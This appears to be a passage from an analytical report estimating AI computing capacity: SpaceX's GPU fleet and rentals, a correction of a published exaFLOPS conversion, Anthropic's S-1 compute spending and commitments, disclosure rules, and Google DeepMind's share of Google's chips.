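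By September 2026 the chip count had risen again. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, puts the total after that addition at nearly 1.44 million, which implies that about 780,000 GPUs were in operation at the time. Subtracting Colossus 1's 230,000 leaves 550,000 at Colossus 2. Around the time of the listing, robonomics had already given 550,000 as Colossus 2's current capacity in *SpaceX*, an investor's notes on the prospectus. That was probably premature, because 780,000 GPUs would need about 1.56 GW of IT power, more than the 1.4 GW that SpaceX reported for the whole company at the end of June.

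### What "nameplate" seems to measure

SpaceX does not define nameplate, but the chip counts allow a rough test of whether it means IT power or facility power. For each date, the table below divides SpaceX's figure by the IT power of the chips probably running, calculated from Epoch AI's IT watts per chip. The ratio should be 1 if nameplate means IT power and should equal the PUE, perhaps 1.2, if it means facility power.

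| End of | Nameplate (GW) | Chips probably running | Their IT power (GW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.4 | Colossus 1, if complete by then | 0.35 | 1.13 |
| September 2025 | 0.6 | The same plus 110,000 GB200s | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| March 2026 | 1.0 | The same plus 110,000 GB300s | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| June 2026 | 1.4 | About 670,000 GPUs | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| September 2026 | 1.7 | About 780,000 GPUs | 1.56 | 1.09 |

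The ratios fall between the two readings, so they don't settle which is right. Rounding matters a lot in the early rows, since 0.4 GW could be anything from 0.35 to 0.45. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's allowance for equipment outside the servers is also larger than the gap between the readings. The March row has the most reliable chip counts, because they come from the prospectus, and it supports the facility-power reading. The June 2026 row is less reliable, because Epoch AI's 1.4 million H100e is a "mid-2026" figure from a September document and may include chips that arrived in July or August.

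On this evidence, treating SpaceX's gigawatts as IT power overstates the fleet by about a fifth at most, which is a smaller error than ignoring chip generation. SpaceX had 832 H100e per nameplate megawatt in March 2026. Its fleet in September comes to 1.67 million H100e, or about 980 per megawatt. The ratio rose because nearly all the chips SpaceX added were Blackwells.

Some of the installed chips may not have had enough electricity. Morales reports that SpaceX is building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring its systems fully online.

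### Counting rented chips once

SpaceX began renting out its chips in May 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), its AI revenue now comes mainly from tenants such as Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI, not from its own models. SpaceX still owns the rented chips, so they stay in its nameplate total, but they also count towards the capacity its tenants use.

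Epoch AI subtracts Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents in full, from SpaceXAI's mid-2026 fleet of 1.4 million H100 equivalents (H100e). This removes about 280,000 H100e and leaves around 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. Epoch AI does not subtract any of Colossus 2, though it says Anthropic may also have part of it.

In a prospectus passage that robonomics quotes, SpaceX says it provides Anthropic with approximately 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has only 230,000, so the other 95,000 must be at Colossus 2. Counted as Blackwells, those 95,000 equal 240,000 H100e, and subtracting them lowers SpaceXAI's share to about 880,000 H100e.

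Google's contract covers about 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month from October 2026, with capacity arriving over the preceding months. Reflection AI pays $150 million a month from July, but the number of chips isn't public. At Google's price of roughly $8,400 per GPU per month, $150 million would rent about 18,000 GPUs, which would use about 40 megawatts if they were GB300s. Dividing Reflection's yearly payment of $1.8 billion by the prices per gigawatt per year that robonomics uses gives 41 to 72 megawatts. robonomics suggests 140 to 250 megawatts because it divides the value of the whole contract, $6.3 billion, by those yearly prices.

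| Tenant | GPUs | H100e | Left for SpaceXAI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole fleet, mid-2026) | about 670,000 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million |
| Anthropic, Colossus 1 | 230,000 | 276,000 | 1.12 million |
| Anthropic, Colossus 2 | 95,000 | 240,000 | 0.88 million |
| Reflection AI, from July | about 18,000 | 45,000 | 0.84 million |
| Google, in full from October | 110,000 | 278,000 | 0.56 million |

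With all three contracts in force, the tenants would rent 60 percent of SpaceX's mid-2026 fleet. The fleet's 1.4 million H100e can correctly be counted by owner, which assigns all of it to SpaceX, or by user, which assigns 0.56 million to SpaceXAI and 0.84 million to the tenants. A total that credits SpaceX with the whole fleet and the tenants with the chips they rent would count 0.84 million H100e twice.

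The last row is a worst case, because the fleet kept growing while Google's chips were being handed over. Using the September count of 780,000 GPUs, SpaceXAI would have about 830,000 H100e left after the same deductions. But Johnsen said in August that SpaceX had contracted another $6.7 billion of rentals, from new tenants or larger orders, over six months starting in October. At Google's price, that would pay for an average of about 130,000 more GPUs, or 340,000 H100e.

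These deductions could also end before the contracts expire in 2029. After an initial period, either side can end the Anthropic or the Google agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then take back several hundred thousand H100e for its own training within a quarter. It would lose the rental income, but its nameplate figure would stay the same.

SpaceXAI also rents capacity from others, which counts toward the total it uses but not the total SpaceX owns. In 2024 xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s from the cloud company Oracle, and Epoch AI thinks it probably kept them. Epoch AI estimates that the company had 30,000 to 120,000 H100e outside the Colossus sites at the end of 2025. It bases the upper end on the prospectus, where the rise in "infrastructure and cloud computing" costs suggests cloud spending of at most about $3 billion a year, and more likely $1 billion to $2 billion. Asianet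 Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight* reports that Musk said he later tried to move inference to other companies' chips to free his own for training, but found none available, not even old H100s.

### From 10 gigawatts to exaFLOPS

In August, Musk told employees that SpaceX was aiming for 10 GW by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* converts this target to exaFLOPS. Its method is sound, but two errors in applying it change the results, one by 4 percent and the other by a factor of a thousand.

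The article assumes that the existing 1.4 GW stays unchanged and that the other 8.6 GW consists entirely of Rubin systems with 72 GPUs per rack. It treats nameplate capacity as facility power, with a PUE of 1.2, and allocates 70 to 80 percent of the IT power to the GPUs, at 2.3 kilowatts each.

| Step | As printed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| New facility power | 8.6 GW | 8.6 GW |
| IT power | 6.88 GW | 7.17 GW |
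| Power for the GPUs | 4.82 to 5.50 GW | 5.02 to 5.73 GW |
| Number of GPUs | 2.09 to 2.39 million | 2.18 to 2.49 million |
| Number of racks | 29,083 to 33,236 | 30,294 to 34,622 |
| FP4 for inference (sparse) | 105 to 120 exaFLOPS | 109 to 125 zettaFLOPS |
| FP4 for training (dense) | 73 to 84 exaFLOPS | 76 to 87 zettaFLOPS |
| FP8 (dense) | 37 to 42 exaFLOPS | 38 to 44 zettaFLOPS |
| FP64 | 70 to 80 exaFLOPS | 72 to 82 exaFLOPS |

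The second row contains a small error. IT power should be 8.6 GW divided by the PUE of 1.2, but the printed 6.88 GW is 8.6 multiplied by 0.8. That would be right if cooling and losses took a fifth of the power, but at a PUE of 1.2 they take a sixth. Earlier in the same article, Tom's Hardware correctly divides 1.4 GW by 1.2 to get 1.17 GW.

The large error is in the three low-precision rows. Dividing the printed 105 exaFLOPS by 29,083 racks gives 3.6 petaFLOPS per rack. NVIDIA's specification for Rubin is 2 zettaFLOPS from 40,000 GPUs, which equals 50 petaFLOPS per GPU and 3,600 petaFLOPS per rack of 72. The article evidently treated 3.6 exaFLOPS per rack as 3.6 petaFLOPS. For dense FP8, the printed total gives about 1.3 petaFLOPS per rack, while NVIDIA's figures give 1,260. The FP64 row doesn't need this correction, because a Rubin rack delivers only about 2.4 petaFLOPS at that precision.

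A reader could have caught the error without the specification. The printed totals make the cluster faster at FP64 than at FP8, but any modern AI chip is faster at FP8. Also, 42 exaFLOPS of dense FP8 requires only 21,000 H100s, about a tenth of the number of Hopper chips at Colossus 1.

The recomputed 2.18 to 2.49 million GPUs are equivalent to 19 to 22 million H100s (H100e), about as many as Epoch AI had counted worldwide by April 2026.

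The assumed GPU share of IT power matters more than the PUE error. In Epoch AI's figures for the GB200, IT power is 1.74 times GPU power, so the GPUs account for 57 percent of it. If Rubin racks were similar, the 8.6 GW would support only 1.8 million GPUs, or about 16 million H100e. NVIDIA's own density of 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts instead raises the estimate to 2.9 million GPUs, or 25 million H100e, perhaps because NVIDIA runs each GPU below the article's 2.3 kilowatts.

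SpaceX's later plans also undermine the assumption that all new chips will be Rubins. Musk said in October that the company was bringing 200,000 GB300s online each month through the end of the year. If SpaceX starts 2027 with 3 GW of older chips, only 7 GW of the 10 would be Rubins. On the article's other assumptions, the whole fleet would be about 19 to 21 million H100e, compared with 21 to 23 million if Rubins filled all 8.6 GW.

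### The targets for 2027 and the pace so far

SpaceX raised its projections for computing capacity within eleven weeks. On the August call, Musk said that the company would end 2026 with over 2 GW and that the total at the end of 2027 might be "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5". In October, the company raised its 2026 target to between 2.5 and 3 GW. Musk then spoke of adding another 10 GW during 2027 and said he "would be surprised" by less than 13 GW at the end of that year.

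| Path from 1.7 GW in September 2026 | GW at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Repeating the best quarter so far (0.4 GW) | 3.7 |
| Repeating the past year's growth rate (2.8-fold) | 6.2 |
| Forecast by the investment firm ARK | just under 8 |
| Musk's target in August | about 10 |
| Musk's expectation in October | at least 13 |

Adding 10 GW in a year means averaging 2.5 GW a quarter, six times what SpaceX added in its best quarter to date. Even the August target requires faster growth than the company managed over the past year, when it started from a much smaller base.

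The target for the end of 2026 is easier to believe, because three separate statements roughly agree. To reach it, SpaceX has to add 0.8 to 1.3 GW in the fourth quarter. Adding 200,000 GB300s a month for three months would draw 1.3 GW of IT power. The company also expects capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the quarter, according to *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%* (Keith, 2026). At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 1 GW, or less after subtracting what SpaceX spends on rockets and satellites.

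The 1.44 million GPUs that Morales reports for the end of 2026 would be equivalent to about 3.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's own forecast, from September, was much lower, at about 1.8 million H100e for Colossus 2 by early 2027, or 2.1 million with Colossus 1. The forecast predates the new target, and SpaceX may put some of the chips at other sites. The next quarterly figure should show whether the target or the forecast was closer.

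Money is a more serious problem for 2027. *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, from the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, puts the cost of a gigawatt at $30 billion to $50 billion, so 10 GW would cost $300 billion to $500 billion. Before the October call, analysts expected SpaceX to spend $162 billion in 2027, enough for 3 to 5 GW at that price. The company had about $90 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX delivers blockbuster Q3 results as Super Intelligence segment booms* (2026). Hargreaves Lansdown expects it to need more money within six months and calls 10 GW in a year "a massive ask", mostly because of the land, power and chips involved.

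SpaceX replies that new chips pay for themselves in less than a year at current rents, so each batch could finance the next. Bavto (2026) points out that SpaceX never said on the August call what that calculation includes. If it covers the chips but not the buildings, power plant and cooling, a whole site takes longer to pay for itself. The argument also depends on rents staying at severe-shortage levels while SpaceX and its competitors add capacity as fast as they can.

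Chips may be less of an obstacle. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) quotes Musk as expecting "a very significant percentage" of NVIDIA's GPUs in 2027, though he gave no number. His one specific milestone is a training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin "computers" by the end of June 2027. If he meant GPUs, the cluster would equal about 3.9 million H100e, more than twice the fleet of September 2026. But in August he had used "computer" to mean a whole rack, and 440,000 racks would hold 32 million GPUs, which is impossible on that schedule.

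Musk sees power, cooling and infrastructure as the tighter constraints. He also wants to add 20 GW of power and cooling in 2027, a separate target from the 13 GW of compute. A site with electricity and cooling but no chips has no computing capacity, so the 20 GW should not be included in the nameplate series.

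## Anthropic: what a stock-market filing reveals

Anthropic has not published its total computing capacity in exaFLOPS, chips or gigawatts. The best public information is in the registration statement (Form S-1) that it had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, and nearly all of it is in dollars. Computing cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and by November it had committed to pay about $900 billion more by 2045. Converting dollars into chips requires a price per chip-hour, and prices rose so much in 2026 that the same quarterly bill could correspond to 1 million or 4 million H100e, depending on the price used.

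Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its stock-market filing to the SEC. It filed the public version on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The share sale later that month raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### What Anthropic spends on computing

The table draws mainly on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) and the research firm Sacra. The rows for the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from subtracting published figures for other periods.

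| Period | Compute expense ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 2.3 | 1.2 | $0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2.0 | 1.4 | $0.67 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 3.4 | 4.7 | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 5.6 | 11.6 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 9.9 | 17.0 | $1.72 |

At the latest quarter's rate, the total is nearly $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

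The Information had earlier reported a leaked figure of $6.8 billion for Anthropic's spending on cloud computing in 2025. The filing gives $4.4 billion for the first nine months, which would leave $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter. That is between the amounts spent in the quarters before and after, so the leaked figure was probably about right.

Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead but records the expense only when the capacity becomes available. The expense therefore includes available capacity that sits idle but excludes capacity booked for later.

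### Serving customers and research

Tom's Hardware estimates that less than a third of Anthropic's computing spending goes to serving customers. It bases the estimate on the three lines of the accounts that include computing costs: cost of revenue (running Claude for paying customers), research and development, and sales and marketing.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
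|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The bottom row includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, which is inference rather than training. That use may be large, since more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's code in September came from Claude, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Anthropic also runs its machines as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between uses.

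The research share is higher than the half that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025, but the two figures cover different periods. Anthropic says customers want more computing capacity than it has. The low share for serving customers may therefore reflect how much capacity Anthropic chose to keep for research, as well as how efficiently Claude runs.

### Why the published totals of commitments differ

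Between September and November, Anthropic and the press published five different totals for what the company had agreed to spend on future computing.

| Total | Date in 2026 | Who added it up | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Press, from the confidential draft | Contracts with six partners |
| $542 to 567 billion | October | Press, from the public filing | $417 billion of agreements, plus reserved TPU capacity |
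| $782 to 807 billion | October | Press, from the public filing | Every deal with a stated amount, including reserved TPU capacity |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic | Purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | Anthropic | The same, updated |

Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* gives the lowest total, which consists of $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for SpaceX, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and at least $20 billion for AMD. Reuters reports that about 80 percent is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts add up to $414 billion, which is also about 80 percent of the total.

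By late October, the SpaceX contracts had risen to as much as $120.5 billion and Microsoft's to $44.9 billion, and Anthropic had added contracts with the cloud companies Nscale ($44.6 billion) and Lambda ($41.3 billion). Added up the same way as before, and with a small increase for Google, the total is now $657 billion. The rest of Tom's Hardware's $782 to 807 billion is an estimated $125 to 150 billion for TPU capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic pays for this capacity only if the suppliers make it available and certain conditions are met. MarketWatch also arrived at $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

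UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) repeats Fortune's total of $542 to 567 billion, which adds the same reserved capacity to $417 billion of agreements. Anthropic probably signed those agreements after the end of 2025, not before then as UA.News says, because its purchase commitments at that date were only $55 billion and its large contracts with Google and Amazon start in spring 2026.

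Journalists had to calculate these totals themselves because Anthropic redacted its own in the October filing. A week later, it disclosed the figure of $895 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that this figure excludes the reserved TPU capacity and the AMD deal because neither has a fixed dollar commitment. It is still higher than the press totals. The fixed and maximum amounts for the named partners add up to about $640 billion, so at least $250 billion must come from contracts missing from the press lists. These are most likely data centre leases, since payments run to 2045. Purchase commitments make up $314 billion of the total, which leaves about $581 billion for leases.

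Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives the final figure, $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that $447.5 billion, about half of the total, is due before December 2030, or about $105 billion a year. These dated amounts are more useful than any of the five totals for comparing Anthropic's plans with those of other companies.

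Some of the commitments are also much weaker than others. The 90-day exit clause in the SpaceX contracts takes effect when their initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Anthropic could leave after paying about $22 billion more, based on the full rate of $3.1 billion a month from December. The Google and Amazon contracts require minimum payments even if Anthropic uses nothing.

### One deal in several units

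A few of these contracts also have a figure in gigawatts or chips, which corresponds only loosely to the dollar amount. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes the Amazon deal as more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 GW. The dollar figure is a minimum and the gigawatt figure a maximum, so dividing one by the other gives a meaningless price. At the $14.5 billion per gigawatt per year that OpenAI paid in 2025, running 5 GW for ten years would cost $725 billion, about seven times the stated minimum. Amazon's own chips are cheaper, but surely not by a factor of seven.

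The figures for Anthropic's October 2025 deal with Google are more consistent with one another. The deal covered up to 1 million TPUs, "well over" a gigawatt and "tens of billions of dollars", according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). If the chips were all Ironwoods, a million would draw about 1.1 GW and equal 2.3 million H100e.

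The Broadcom leases can be converted too, because lenders have disclosed how part of the arrangement works. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a special-purpose company that borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than 1 GW of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5 percent on the unprotected part.

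The full $161.2 billion of Broadcom rent would pay for at least 4.7 GW of equipment, at no more than $34.5 billion per gigawatt. This assumes that the rent, which excludes interest, roughly equals the price of the equipment, and that later systems cost the same per gigawatt. The rent does not cover the buildings. Separate loans of $15.2 billion back five data centres, with 1.43 GW of IT power, that are being developed for Anthropic through the cloud company Fluidstack.

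Anthropic's lease commitment, the equipment company's debt and Broadcom's guarantee all relate to the same racks, so anyone adding up the industry's commitments from all three companies' disclosures would count those racks up to three times.

### From dollars to chips: the end of 2024

Spending is the only basis for estimating Anthropic's capacity in 2024, since no one has published a power figure for that year. Epoch AI divides the annual spending rate by the price of one H100e for a year, which is the hourly price times 8,760. This requires the spending rate on a specific date, but the press reported only yearly totals of $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. A smooth curve through both gives about $4 billion a year at the end of December 2024. Epoch AI thinks spending probably grew faster later in 2025, which would make the rate at the start of the year lower, so it uses $3.58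 billion.

The estimate assumes a price of $1.95 per H100-equivalent (H100e) hour. One-year H100 rentals had fallen to just over $2 an hour, and Anthropic probably paid less because it signs longer contracts and uses Google's and Amazon's cheaper chips, but its bill may also include storage and other extras. Dividing $3.58 billion by $1.95 × 8,760 hours in a year gives 209,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 145,000 to 298,000.

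Dividing the whole year's $2.5 billion by the same price would have given only 146,000 H100e, so the choice of date matters as much as the choice of price. The filing now shows compute expense running at an annual rate of $4.7 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.2 billion in the third quarter. Extending that growth backwards gives about $3.2 billion a year at the end of 2024, or 187,000 H100e. This extrapolation is crude, but it supports Epoch AI's decision to use a figure below $4 billion.

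### The end of 2025: 42 percent of the spending, 75 percent of the power

For the end of 2025, Epoch AI bases its estimate on power instead, starting from the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's investor memo. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per megawatt, used 52 percent of the power, and that NVIDIA chips and TPUs, at 977 H100e per megawatt, used the rest. At the resulting average of 865 H100e per megawatt, the estimate is 1.19 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

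Raising the assumed share of Trainium2 from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate by only 15 percent. Project Rainier, the group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, provides a partial check. Epoch AI puts the project's Indiana campus at about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, and a site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, at about 200,000 H100e. Adding NVIDIA chips and TPUs makes a total above 1 million H100e plausible.

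The memo puts Anthropic's power at about 75 percent of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill is only 42 percent as large, and that difference still needs explaining. The gap is actually slightly wider, because Anthropic pays for the computing when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, while OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent machines at Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that this computing is roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total.

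The filing provides a test of Epoch AI's suggestion that Anthropic added capacity late in the year. Anthropic's spending rate at the end of December, midway between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, was about $11.4 billion a year. That is 47 percent of OpenAI's estimated $24.4 billion, so timing explains only a small part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's chips do less work per megawatt. Measured in H100e instead of gigawatts, its fleet was 68 percent of OpenAI's.

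On these figures, Anthropic spent 47 percent as much as OpenAI for 68 percent as much computing capacity. For both figures to be right, Anthropic must have paid about $1.10 per H100e-hour while OpenAI paid $1.60. A discount of 31 percent is believable for a company that relies on Trainium and TPUs, particularly when the sellers are also its investors. But OpenAI may have overstated Anthropic's power in its memo. If Anthropic paid $1.34, Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's long contracts, its spending would have rented about 970,000 H100e. Both totals are well within Epoch AI's range.

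The change of method also affects the calculated growth. Estimated capacity rose 5.7-fold in one year, from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100e, while the spending rate rose only about 3.2-fold. Falling prices can explain the difference, but so can an error in either capacity estimate.

### How rising prices upset the method

The spending method worked well enough while prices fell steadily and most customers had similar contracts, but neither was true in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing to produce them. The table shows how prices changed.

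| Rental | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|
| H100 on a one-year contract, 2023 | about $3 |
| Anthropic in 2024, Epoch AI's assumption | $1.95 |
| Three-year contracts, August 2025 | $1.30 to $1.60 |
| Anthropic at the end of 2025, implied by the power estimate | $1.10 |
| Google's rental from SpaceX, full rate from October 2026 | about $4.50 |

The last row converts Google's monthly price per GPU, assuming the GPUs are Blackwells. The result is roughly three times what a long contract cost a year earlier. Part of that increase pays for Google's right to end the contract at short notice.

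Anthropic also had to buy at such prices. According to The Tribune, the company attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term capacity, which was significantly more expensive than its long-term contracts, and it expects to use more short-term capacity. It did not disclose a price per chip.

Anthropic's third-quarter expense was $39.5 billion at a yearly rate. If it still paid $1.10 per H100e-hour for everything, it could have rented 4.1 million H100e with that money, compared with 1 million at $4.50. If it paid $4.50 for the quarter's $5 billion of short-term capacity and $1.10 for the rest, it would have rented about 2.5 million. These would need 2.9 GW at the 2025 fleet's efficiency, which is at least compatible with the 3 to 4 GW that OpenAI predicted in its memo for the end of the year.

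Compute expense rose 2.9-fold between the first and third quarters, but in the mixed case the number of H100e would have risen only about 1.8-fold, because the price also rose. An estimate that kept the price fixed would have overstated the growth in chips.

Even the split is uncertain. If all $5 billion fell in the third quarter, everything else cost $4.9 billion, less than the second quarter's total of $5.6 billion. Either Anthropic was already using a lot of short-term capacity in the spring, or part of the $5 billion belongs to later quarters. Anthropic's move from renting cloud services to leasing chips directly will complicate the method further, because an equipment lease excludes much of what an hourly cloud price covers, such as the building and electricity.

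### Which laws bring such facts out

American securities law required the disclosure of most of the figures above. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company selling shares to the public must register them, and the SEC's Regulation S-K lists what the registration statement must contain. Companies have to describe material cash requirements from known contracts and file important contracts as exhibits, though they may redact some terms. Information is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. Companies therefore disclose dollar amounts, dates and cancellation terms, but not a standard measure of computing capacity.

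The regulation's item on property comes closest to requiring companies to disclose computing capacity. It calls for information, where material, on the productive capacity and use of a company's principal physical properties. That suits a factory owner better than a company that rents nearly all its machines. SpaceX reports its capacity in gigawatts to investors, while Tom's Hardware found no gigawatt figures in Anthropic's filing, so companies evidently have considerable freedom over whether to disclose them.

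Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing used to train each model, for instance in FLOP, along with the training time and energy consumption. They must give this to the EU's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. The documentation also wouldn't show the size of a company's fleet. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about three days on 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of dense FP16 peak, or a month on 10,000. Dividing the FLOP by the training time gives the average speed of the machines used for that run, which is only a lower limit on the company's total capacity.

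President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, went further by directing the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, including its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or 100 exaFLOPS. Like Tesla's target of the same size, it did not specify a number format. In September 2024 the department proposed a detailed rule that at least excluded sparse figures. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

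None of these measures requires a company to disclose its total computing capacity. The 2023 order would have come closest, but companies would have reported each cluster separately to the government, and smaller sites would have been exempt. Amazon and Google, which own the machines Anthropic uses, would probably have had to do most of the reporting on them.

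## Google and Meta: large fleets with undisclosed uses

Google and Meta run their AI labs mostly on chips they own, so outsiders can't estimate the labs' computing capacity from cloud spending, as they can for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned 4.98 million H100 equivalents (H100e), probably more than any other company, and Meta owned 2.31 million. These fleets also power search, social media feeds and advertising, and Google rents some of its chips to cloud customers. Neither company publishes the share that goes to its lab. Epoch AI estimates that share at 1.58 million H100e for Google DeepMind and about 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs, but both figures involve a good deal of guesswork.

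### From Google's fleet to DeepMind's share

Epoch AI starts with the chips Google has bought. It estimates the number of TPUs mainly from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. For NVIDIA chips, Epoch AI takes NVIDIA's total sales and assigns Google about 9 percent of them in 2025, based on analysts' estimates and NVIDIA's remarks about its largest customers. It then removes chips that are not yet running and applies a formula:

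**DeepMind's H100e = running fleet × (cloud share × DeepMind's part of the cloud half + internal share × DeepMind's part of the internal half)**

DeepMind gets part of the cloud half because Google Cloud sells businesses access to Gemini, DeepMind's main model. With the median values, DeepMind's share is 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57, or 46 percent of the 3.42 million running H100e. The 90 percent range is 1.0 to 2.6 million H100e. The last column below shows how far each input would move the result if the others stayed at their medians.

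| Input | Median | 90 percent range | Basis | DeepMind's H100e across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25 to 5.85 million | Chip makers' revenue, analysts | 1.35 to 1.86 million |
| Share running | 69% | 55 to 88% | A few reports on installation times | 1.26 to 2.02 million |
| Cloud share | 50% | 45 to 55% | Google's finance chief | 1.54 to 1.61 million |
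| DeepMind's part of the cloud half | 35% | 20 to 61% | Judgement | 1.32 to 2.02 million |
| DeepMind's part of the internal half | 57% | 40 to 81% | Judgement | 1.28 to 1.98 million |

The cloud share is the only input that Google has disclosed, and it matters least, because DeepMind has a large part of both the cloud half and the other half. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said that "just over half of our ML compute" (machine-learning computing) would go to the cloud business in 2026. The figure for 2025, "around half", comes from a press report of her remarks at a conference. Both figures were plans, and she didn't say whether they were shares of dollars, power or operations.

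### The evidence for DeepMind's share

In the cloud half, Epoch AI reasons that Gemini's business customers probably used fewer than 1 million H100e. It ranks Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI in sales of AI to businesses, and it thinks Anthropic used fewer than 1 million for all its inference. The limit is loose, since the whole cloud half was only about 1.7 million.

The best clue to how Google uses the internal half is a line in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which consists mainly of shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, close to OpenAI's research budget of $19 billion. DeepMind's computing is also cheaper than OpenAI's, because Google designs its own chips and DeepMind pays no cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI puts the cost below $1 per H100e-hour. If half of the $16.8 billion went on computing at that $1 rate, it would pay for about 960,000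 H100e for a year, or 56 percent of the internal half. But the share spent on computing is a guess, and the line also includes legal and philanthropic costs.

SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate, that DeepMind's training takes about 40 percent of all Google's computing. This is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement, because if the cloud business has half, only 10 percent, or about 340,000 H100e, would be left for search, YouTube, advertising, maps and the consumer version of Gemini. Meta's feeds and advertisements alone use about 830,000 H100e on Epoch AI's figures, and Google's advertising business has similar revenue to Meta's. If Google needed as many for the same purpose, DeepMind could have at most about half of the internal fleet, so Epoch AI's 57 percent may be slightly high.

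In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said that Google allocates computing capacity by starting with what DeepMind needs to train frontier models. He also said that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had had enough capacity to meet demand. This allocation can change quickly. Ashkenazi told a Morgan Stanley conference in March that Google mostly uses TPUs internally and moves that capacity to wherever it is needed, according to Alphabet's transcript (2026).

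DeepMind's share of Google's computing is also hard to define. Google uses Gemini models to match advertisements to searches, so the chips that do this could count as running a DeepMind model or as serving the advertising business.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 420,000 H100e at the end of 2024, with a range of 214,000 to 775,000. This implies that DeepMind's capacity grew almost fourfold in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's share of Google's fleet was about the same in both years, so nearly all of the estimated growth comes from the larger fleet and is not evidence that Google changed its priorities.

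### Why a third of the chips may not be running

On these figures, Google had bought about 1.5 million H100e that were not yet running at the end of 2025, more than Anthropic's entire fleet. The gap comes from deployment lag, the delay between a chip's sale and its first use. Its effect depends on how fast the fleet is growing:

**Share running = (yearly growth factor)^(−lag in years)**

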